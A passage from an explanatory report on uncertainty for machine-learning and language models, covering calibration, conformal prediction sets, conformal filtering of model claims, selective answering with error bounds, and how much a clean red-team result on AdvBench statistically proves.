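and the largest of them usually serves as the model's confidence. The simplest safeguard is a threshold that a developer picks by hand. Above 0.9, say, the system acts, and below it a person decides. But nothing in training guarantees that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A model is calibrated if confidence and accuracy agree in this way at every level.

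The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Testers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that reports 70% for every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated. However, its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong, because they are all the same.

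Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every raw score by the same number τ before applying softmax. With two labels scored 4 and 1, the confidence in the first label is 95%, and τ = 2 lowers it to 82%. A developer fits τ on labeled examples kept out of training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

Temperature scaling works well on ordinary test images. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), it cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. Before scaling, ConvNeXt and two other recent models were underconfident, whereas earlier research had mostly found overconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) also reports underconfidence in two brain-scan classifiers, where a temperature of about 0.62 reduced the error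 from roughly 7 points to 2.

The fitted temperature suits only the kind of data it was fitted on. On the most heavily corrupted images in Hekler and colleagues' tests, scaling raised the calibration error of another model, EVA, by 3.4 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for satellite images. With a temperature fitted on clear images, models pretrained on satellite data had an average error of 40.3 points under heavy cloud, compared with 40.0 without scaling.

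### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model gives two numerical signals of its confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, and the confidence it states when asked. Companies often withhold the probabilities, so users may have only the stated figure. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and on math word problems (MathQA). They also fitted a temperature without labeled answers, by bringing each model's probabilities closer to those of its pretrained version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

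| Models and test | Signal | Average calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Softmax | 9.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Softmax | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 language models, MedMCQA | Token probabilities | 31.9 | 5.1 |
| 7 language models, MathQA | Token probabilities | 26.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 language models, MedMCQA | Stated confidence | 38.3 | |
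| 7 language models, MathQA | Stated confidence | 52.2 | |

The ImageNet rows come from Hekler and colleagues, who grouped predictions differently, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. Luo and colleagues used only open-weight models, most of them small.

Larger commercial models do better, but unevenly. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that eleven models, most of them commercial, stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%.

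ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing at random and honestly reporting 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not isolate calibration.

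The largest gap appeared on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

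Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports they reviewed on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

A score that ranks cases well but has the wrong numerical values is good raw material for conformal prediction, which uses only the ranking. The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction, its most widely used form:

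1. Set aside n labeled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the softmax probability of the true label.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores, and find the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

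With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.15 for "dog" gets the set {cat, fox}, and one with 0.97 for "cat" gets {cat}.

Coverage follows from ranking the score of the new example's true label together with the 99 calibration scores, from lowest to highest, assuming no ties. If all 100 examples are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score. This means that its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

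For any n, the same argument gives coverage of k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only increase coverage. The argument requires no assumptions about the model's quality or the shape of the data distribution.

Very small calibration sets give valid but uninformative guarantees. With eight examples and α = 0.1, k is 8.1 rounded up, or 9. There is no ninth-smallest score among eight, so the method sets q to infinity and returns every label. It needs at least nine examples to exclude any label, and with exactly nine, q is the highest score. For 99% coverage, it needs at least 99 examples.

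### How much coverage varies

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A developer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one puts q too low. The 2024 book *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that, if no scores are tied, the true coverage for a given calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets leave the true coverage below 85%.

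With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 1 percentage point, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many examples enough for most purposes. A developer with only 99 examples can instead use the 95th smallest score as the threshold. This makes the prediction sets larger, but coverage is then at least 90% for about 97.5% of calibration sets. The calculation uses the same binomial arithmetic as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

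### What the guarantee gets from the heuristic

Coverage holds even if the score is useless. Suppose a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores every label with random noise. Each label, including the true one, then has about a 90% chance of falling below q. The method returns around 900 labels per photograph, which include the true one 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but barely narrow down what the photograph shows.

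With a good score, conformal prediction gives the same coverage as with a poor one, but its sets contain only one or two labels. All the useful information comes from the model. Conformal prediction only finds the cutoff at which the sets include a chosen share of true labels, so it calibrates the heuristic score rather than replacing it.

Developers can also change how errors are distributed across inputs by choosing a different score. The softmax score above gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that its sets tend to include the correct label too rarely for hard groups of inputs and too often for easy ones. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, ranks the labels from most to least likely and scores each by adding its probability to those of all labels ranked above it. The coverage guarantee stays the same, and the sets adjust better to difficult inputs.

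This guarantee is much easier to obtain than the certificates for image classifiers. It requires a few hundred labeled examples and a sort of their scores, works with any trained model, and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. If future cases resemble the calibration data, a developer has little reason to pick a threshold by hand instead. Open-ended text is harder to handle because it has no fixed list of labels, and conformal methods for it work differently, for example by filtering out doubtful claims.

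### Coverage for groups and individuals

The guarantee is only an average, so a method can meet a 90% target with 95% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest. The higher coverage in the larger group does not help patients in the smaller one.

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. With continuous measurements such as blood pressure, a calibration set almost never contains a patient exactly like the new one. Without assuming smoothness, the new patient's outcomes could be completely different from those of near neighbors, and intervals that allow for this must have infinite average length.

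Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with at least 99.5% coverage overall achieve this, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better when the inputs are continuous, so the guarantee requires 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones.

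Conformal intervals with 99.5% coverage have been described as extremely wide, but their width depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% interval is only 43% wider than a 95% one. If extreme errors are frequent, it could be many times wider. A 99.5% interval also needs at least 199 calibration examples, whatever the distribution.

The practical fix is to name the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. This guarantees the chosen coverage within every named group but leaves less data for each. If ten groups share 1,000 examples, each has about 100, so coverage in each group again varies by about 3 points. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the idea to overlapping groups and achieves exact coverage for them by using some randomization. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the coverage error can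 shrink with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as much data. These guarantees do not extend to groups that were not named in advance.

### Repairs for shifting data

A hospital that calibrates a model on last year's patients may see different patients this year. If the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and answers is the same, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration score by how much more common that kind of input has become, then find q using the weighted scores.

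These weights reduce the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb puts at (Σw)² / Σw². Suppose older patients make up a tenth of 1,000 calibration cases but half of new ones. Each older patient gets a weight of 5 and each younger one 5/9, so the effective sample size is 360. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage becomes more variable as a result. Developers also rarely know the weights exactly, and errors in estimating them from data weaken the guarantee.

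When data keep changing in unknown ways, the method can adjust itself after every case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value a, which they update by

a ← a + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers a, which enlarges the next set. Since a never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ, the upward and downward steps must nearly cancel, and that forces the long-run miss rate toward α. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and a starting at 0.1, the rate is within 9.1 points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

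The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks, but it is weak. When the adjusted error level a falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer. A forecaster could even meet the guarantee by returning every possible value nine days in ten and no values on the tenth. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, so it suits forecasting electricity demand better than diagnosing cancer.

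### Attacks on prediction sets

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows in experiments on CIFAR-10 that ordinary conformal coverage fails when the calibration images are clean but the test images have been altered by a PGD attack, because the two are no longer exchangeable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can also leave the true label in the prediction set but add so many others that the set becomes useless. Adversarial training is an imperfect remedy because it makes prediction sets larger even on clean images.

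Certificates from randomized smoothing can restore coverage under attack. If no change within the perturbation set can raise a label's score by more than b, the defender can return every label scoring up to q + b. A true label that would have been in the prediction set without the attack then stays in it. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) tightens such bounds to keep the prediction sets small, and extends them to attackers who tamper with the calibration data. Coverage is still an average over inputs, and the method does not stop an attacker from enlarging the prediction sets.

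### Election nights, robots and tumor scans

The Washington Post has used conformal prediction on election nights. Its published code, *elex-live-model*, compares the votes counted so far with a historical baseline and uses demographic data to estimate how many votes are outstanding. It starts with quantile regression, which might predict that turnout in a county will change by between −2% and +6%. In the standard conformal version, the score is how far the true value falls outside the predicted range, and q is the quantile of these scores that gives the desired coverage. If q is 1.5 points, the final interval runs from −3.5% to +7.5%.

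This model affected what the newsroom did. Before the 2020 election, Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) reported that the model would inform news alerts and decisions about where to send reporters. During that year's Texas primary, Bernie Sanders led the count for the first half of the night, but the model alerted the newsroom to Joe Biden's advantage among uncounted ballots.

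But the counties that report first are not a random sample. Early counts usually come from small communities with more in-person voting, according to Stanford News (2021), and the model tries to correct for this by calibrating on demographically similar areas. Exchangeability then holds only if demographics account for the important differences. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès combined conformal inference with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The Post relies on conformal intervals in a real operation, unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, but confidence in them still has to rest partly on heuristic evidence from their performance in past elections.

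*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, a wrong guess could start a fire. The language model proposes several possible actions, and conformal prediction selects a subset. The robot acts if the subset contains one action and asks a person otherwise.

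The guarantee applies to all tasks taken together, not separately to those the robot does without help. Suppose coverage is 90% and the robot acts without help on half of its tasks. If every miss occurs in that half, 20% of its unassisted actions are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the person chooses correctly and that the calibration tasks resemble the ones the robot actually faces. Even with these limitations, it bounds the overall failure rate, which a hand-picked confidence threshold does not.

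In medical imaging, the important error is often the share of a tumor that a model misses. Conformal risk control can bound the average of such a loss. Angelopoulos and Bates, who include tumor segmentation among their worked examples, lower the detection threshold until the average loss on n calibration scans is at most

α − (1 − α)/n,

for a loss between 0 and 1. To guarantee that the model misses no more than 10% of tumor pixels on average, it must miss no more than 9.1% on 99 calibration scans. A model could meet this guarantee by outlining nine patients' tumors perfectly and missing the tenth patient's completely, so a hospital would still need to check how the errors are distributed.

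### Whether prediction sets help people decide

A set with guaranteed coverage is useful to a doctor or an analyst only if it leads to better decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which some participants received conformal sets and others received fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate. The guarantee cannot explain the difference, because both groups had it. The conformal sets varied in size with the difficulty of the case, and that information came from the model's heuristic score.

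The trial does not establish that prediction sets are better than well-calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, because the set does not include the probability of each answer in it. A doctor who sees {benign, malignant} cannot tell whether the chance of cancer is 15% or 60%, and would want to treat those patients differently. For that decision, a temperature-scaled probability could be more useful than the set, even though it has no proven guarantee.

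## Conformal guarantees for language-model answers

A prediction set is practical when there are few possible answers. A written answer can take so many forms that the set might contain a thousand different paragraphs, too many to be useful. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees about a single answer. Some methods delete its doubtful claims, and others withhold the whole answer when the risk of error is too high.

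### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from the fact that a true statement stays true when it is made vaguer. If "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" is true, so is "Lincoln was born in Kentucky." They treat an answer as standing for the set of all statements that imply it. A vaguer answer stands for a larger set, and the answer is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. They can therefore use split conformal prediction to choose how vague the answer must be, without listing the set.

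The method makes an answer vaguer by shortening it. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a score estimates how doubtful each one is, and the method deletes every claim that scores above a cutoff. The score is often computed by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how often the claim recurs.

Suppose a model describes an imaginary bridge in five claims:

| Claim | Doubt score | True? |
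|---|---|---|
| It crosses the River Arl | 0.05 | Yes |
| It opened in 1931 | 0.15 | Yes |
| It is made of steel | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clara Voss designed it | 0.40 | No |
| It is 410 meters long | 0.60 | Yes |

For calibration, people label the claims in 99 answers like this one, and the method records the lowest doubt score of any false claim in each. For the bridge this score is 0.40, so any lower cutoff leaves only true claims. With a 90% target, the cutoff is the 10th lowest of the 99 recorded scores. If a new answer is exchangeable with these, the ranking argument used for prediction sets shows that the lowest doubt score among its false claims has a 90% probability of being above the cutoff, in which case every surviving claim is true.

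If the cutoff is 0.18 and the bridge answer is new, the user sees only the claims about the river and the date. The method has removed one false claim and two true ones. With an 80% target, the cutoff would be the 20th lowest score, perhaps 0.30, and the user would also see the claim about steel.

The guarantee covers all the surviving claims together, so it is harder to meet for long answers. If errors were independent, each claim in a five-claim answer would need to be right about 95.6% of the time for the whole answer to be correct 80% of the time. With 23 claims, each would need to be right 99% of the time. The guarantee does not cover usefulness, so an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

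### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, which asks for biographies; from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions; and from 75% to 95% on the competition problems in MATH. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

The same rule deleted much more from smaller models' answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied it to long answers about people, cities, films and five other subjects. With an 80% target, the rule deleted 82% of the correct claims in Mistral 7B's answers and 81% of those in Gemma-3 12B's. The average answer shrank from roughly 25 claims to four or five.

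The main cause is that the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly. The best of six scores got 0.36 at detecting Mistral's false claims, where random guessing gets 0.19 and a perfect detector would get 1. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the false claims therefore also excludes most of the true ones.

The average number of claims left after filtering gives only a minimum for how many answers end up empty. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) filtered solutions to MATH problems with an average of 7.3 claims each. With a 97% target, a standard hand-designed score left an average of 0.73 claims per solution. Since every non-empty solution keeps at least one claim, at least 27% of the solutions must have been empty. They say hand-designed scores lose up to 60% of true claims, but this result implies a loss closer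 to 90%.

### Adapting the cutoff and training the score

A single cutoff can meet its target on average while missing it for some subjects. With an 80% target, only 65% of Gemma's filtered answers about artworks were wholly correct, against 88% for films. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to predict from each prompt how strict the cutoff should be, then calibrated the adjusted scores. The figures for all eight subjects were then between 78% and 81%.

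The proof still covers only the overall average, so the evenness across subjects is an experimental result. The adjustment also barely reduced the loss of correct claims, deleting 80.7% of Gemma's instead of 81.3%. It removed more claims from some subjects and fewer from others.

Hittesdorf and colleagues tried to keep more claims by improving the score. Scoring a claim by how often it recurs penalizes valid but unusual reasoning. One correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. The model rarely repeated the key steps when it solved the problem again, so the filter deleted all twelve steps. With a trained score that combined recurrence with other features, such as a step's position and its links to other steps, the filter kept nine.

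Training uses smooth approximations of calibration and deletion, so that gradient descent can optimize for keeping true claims. The final filtering uses the exact conformal procedure, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went.

With a 97% target, the trained score raised the average number of surviving claims from 0.73 to 1.76. Hittesdorf and colleagues report this as a 141% improvement, but the method still deleted three-quarters of the solution, and the share of correct results fell up to half a percentage point short of the target. With targets of 98% and 99%, the method deleted every claim, which they attribute to having too few problems with errors in the calibration set. The score also relies heavily on the structure of an argument, so it might favor a well-organized solution that is wrong.

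### Keeping chains of reasoning intact

Deleting one step of a solution can make the next one meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim-by-claim filter that removes an equation but keeps the line that begins "Setting these equal". Their method uses GPT-4o to identify which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if everything it depends on is also kept. With a 90% target, it kept at least 80% of the claims. The proof assumes that the dependency map meets certain conditions. The researchers found that GPT-4o's maps met these conditions in practice, but they had no way to enforce them.

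A method from July 2026 checks each step as the model writes it and, when a step fails, generates a new one from the steps already verified. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) report in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* that, with a 90% target, the method kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for claim-by-claim filtering. It averaged 53 seconds and 16 checks per problem. The results need caution because some of the figures conflict; GPT-4's accuracy on the same physics test, for example, appears as both 43.5% and 45.8%.

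Valid reasoning also does not ensure a correct answer. On MATH, the system of Mo and colleagues scored 93.2% for validity but answered correctly only 48.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no formal guarantee, scored 86.4% for validity and answered correctly 71.2% of the time. A user who mainly wants the correct answer would reasonably prefer DeepSeek-R1.

### Answering only below an error limit

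Selective answering leaves each answer whole and controls which questions the model answers. *COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) gives each answer an uncertainty score and uses labeled examples to choose a cutoff. For each possible cutoff, it counts the wrong answers among those that would pass and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate. It then chooses the highest cutoff that keeps this limit within the user's target. With 95% confidence, the error rate among answered questions is at most the target. This guarantee is more useful than one that averages over all tasks, like that of the robot planner KnowNo, because it covers the answers that users see.

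Strict error limits require many confident, correct calibration answers. Even with no errors, at least 29 answers must pass the cutoff to support a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit, and 299 for a 1% limit. If the model is sometimes confidently wrong, there may be no cutoff that qualifies, in which case the model answers nothing.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN with a 15% limit on error kept 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Conformal alignment, an earlier method with a guarantee, kept 49%. These are averages over 100 runs, and Wang and colleagues counted a run as 0 if its test error exceeded the limit.

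This way of counting explains an odd result for another model, Vicuna-13B. With a 25% limit, Hoeffding's inequality scored 92% and Clopper–Pearson scored 79%, even though Hoeffding's gives a looser bound. A looser bound never accepts more answers from the same data, so at least 13% of the Clopper–Pearson runs must have exceeded the limit. That is more than the 5% the method allows, but the 5% applies to the true error rate, and chance variation in the test questions could explain most of the difference.

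### Adding web search before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct, so the bound limits errors in the verdicts, not in the original answers. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict.

These results are for Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge, on 2,000 questions from each test, half of them used for calibration. HotpotQA is harder than TriviaQA because its questions require facts from several documents.

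| Test and error limit | Error among accepted verdicts | Verdicts accepted | Accepted without web search | Accepted after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 5% | 3% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 8% | 63% | 28% | 1% |
| TriviaQA, 15% | 14% | 91% | 47% | 64% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 16% | 100% | 59% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, 5% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, 10% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, 15% | 13% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
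| HotpotQA, 20% | 18% | 74% | 5% | 30% |

Accepting every verdict after a web search would give an error rate of 16% on TriviaQA and 24% on HotpotQA. A 20% limit on the error rate therefore requires no abstention on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, reducing the error rate to 13% required withholding about half the verdicts, and reducing it to 5% required withholding almost all of them.

A plain threshold on the same score ranks the verdicts identically and differs only in its cutoff. If a developer set the cutoff where 20% of the accepted calibration verdicts are wrong, the true error rate would exceed 20% about half the time. The bound adds a safety margin, which is why the average error on HotpotQA was 18%, but the judge gives somewhat fewer verdicts.

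The last column of the table shows a weakness in the guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, one for each attempt, but Badshah and colleagues search thousands of pairs and pick the one that accepts the most verdicts. Some pairs will look safe by luck. Correcting for the search cuts the share of verdicts accepted on a third test, NQ-Open, from 82% to 5% with a 20% limit.

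Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected cutoffs for their main results because the error rates stayed within the limits in their tests, which is heuristic evidence. They reasonably point out that the correction is much too strict, since neighboring cutoffs accept nearly the same verdicts, and that a better method could keep most of the coverage. COIN avoids the correction by testing cutoffs in order and stopping at the first failure. Its starting point must be fixed in advance and have enough answers below it, because a single correct answer supports an error limit of only 95%.

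A better score also helps. Fine-tuning the judge to predict its own errors raised the share of HotpotQA verdicts accepted under a 10% limit from 4% to 44%, before any correction.

### Testing one question repeatedly

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) bounds the error rate separately for each question. The system samples answers to the question, and an automatic verifier marks each one valid or invalid. If the error rate is provably below the limit, the system returns the next sample; otherwise it abstains. The method needs no calibration set and does not assume that future questions resemble past ones.

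The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B with a 40% error limit, which is too loose for most purposes. The system answered all the easy questions, half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, and the verifier found no errors in the answers it returned. Two heuristic thresholds, one on confidence and one on agreement between samples, accepted nearly all questions. In one group, their error rates were 31% and 28% respectively, both within the 40% limit.

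After n samples with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

√( ln(40 · log₂(2n)) / 2n ).

The bound falls below 40% only after 17 samples. Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions, so the experiment can't have followed the stated formula. A 1% limit would take about 32,000 clean samples per question, compared with 299 for a Clopper–Pearson bound with a sample size fixed in advance. The method also depends on a verifier that can recognize a wrong answer, but a system with a reliable verifier could simply check the answer it was about to return.

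### When the labels are wrong

In all these guarantees, "correct" means correct according to the labels. If the labeler overlooks a false claim in 5% of filtered answers, an 80% guarantee could mean that only 75% are really correct. The opposite error, marking true claims as false, is safer because it makes the cutoff stricter.

Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their claims and compared its labels with human labels on 40 of them. The agreement score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.898, and most of the disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o had marked false. This is encouraging, but 40 claims are too few to rule out a serious problem. Even if GPT-4o had labeled all 40 correctly, its error rate could be as high as 7.2%.

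The choice of labeler can also determine whether a system answers at all. With a 15% limit on NQ-Open, Badshah and colleagues' system accepted 56% of a larger judge's verdicts when a language model labeled the calibration answers, but none when a correct answer had to match the reference exactly or share enough of its words. Strict matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, while a language model may accept wrong ones. The reported error rates don't show which labels are better, because each test used the same kind of labels as its calibration.

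### Changing questions, attacks and dependent samples

Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, and fewer than half of the top results were the same. Error rates stayed within the limits, and the share of verdicts accepted changed by at most six percentage points. However, they used the same questions, so the test does not cover changes in what users ask.

Based on the results by subject, if a service calibrated Gemma on all eight subjects with an 80% target and its users then asked only about artworks, 65% of the filtered answers would be wholly correct. With a 95% target, 9.4% of Mistral's filtered answers about landmarks contained an error, nearly twice the 5% that target allows. The prompt-adaptive cutoff reduced this to 5.3%, but it can learn only from the kinds of prompts in its training data.

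An attacker could do more damage by choosing questions on which the model is confidently wrong, or by planting false statements on pages that a judge is likely to retrieve. Either would break exchangeability, as altered images do for conformal classifiers. The three-month test covered only ordinary changes to the web.

Mohandas's method avoids the problem of changing questions but assumes that repeated samples are independent. If the model runs with little randomness, or the system reuses cached results, 17 samples may be copies of one answer and provide no more evidence than a single sample. Mohandas recommends clearing caches and sampling with more randomness. The extra randomness can change the error rate, so the system must generate the answer it returns with the same settings.

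### What assistants use instead

These methods have been tested on benchmarks, and the papers describe no public assistant that relies on one. A company could use such a method without announcing it, but there are practical reasons not to use one. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires recalibration, and assistants change often. Users would also notice if the method removed four-fifths of the correct claims from an answer.

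Assistants instead rely on heuristics that reduce the average error rate. According to Mohandas, the main ones are retrieving documents for the model to use, training it on human feedback, and detecting false statements after it has written them. Retrieval through web search raised the accuracy of Badshah and colleagues' Qwen3-8B judge from 44% to 88%, before any calibration, on PopQA, a test about less famous people and things. But it also made the judge less certain on 14–29% of questions, depending on the test, often because the pages were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

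Selective answering is the easier guarantee to add to such a system. If a company's assistant handles one stable type of question and already sends uncertain cases to a person, the company could use a few hundred labeled answers to replace its hand-picked threshold with a calibrated one. It would still have to keep checking the labels and recalibrate after each update.

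## What a clean red-team result proves

Suppose a developer runs all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released with the GCG suffix attack, and the model produces no harmful output. If the prompts are independent draws from a larger population of requests, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one in 174. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no harmful output.

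### The precedent from aviation software

Aviation engineers met the same problem decades ago. A common target for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable would take three times as much testing, with no failures.

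Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. That means even odds of lasting as long again, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first watch a billion clean ones. Strong prior confidence can replace some of the testing, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior.

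Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so it does not fit the exception. Language models come closer, because developers can run many prompts in parallel. Anthropic's tests of four classifier designs involved nearly 1.7 million attempts, so 3 million trials are feasible.

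In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts had shifted to the test setup and the "oracle", the program that decides whether each output is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the feasible amount of evidence differs between systems.

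### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the model produces harm either at rate p or at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r = 0.5 means half as often. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. With p = 1% and 520 clean prompts, Λ is 0.073, so even odds fall to about 1 to 14. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so a 50% probability for the higher rate falls only to 44%. At such low rates, we would expect few or no failures under either hypothesis, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

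To reduce the odds by a chosen factor τ, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ] ≈ −ln τ / ( p(1 − r) ).

τ should depend on how bad each mistake is. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, τ should be 0.01.

A simpler standard limits false certification, the chance (1 − p)ⁿ that a model with harm rate p passes every trial by luck. The table gives the number of trials for both standards, with r = 0.5:

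| Harm rate | Chance of passing 520 trials | Trials to keep false certification below 5% | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
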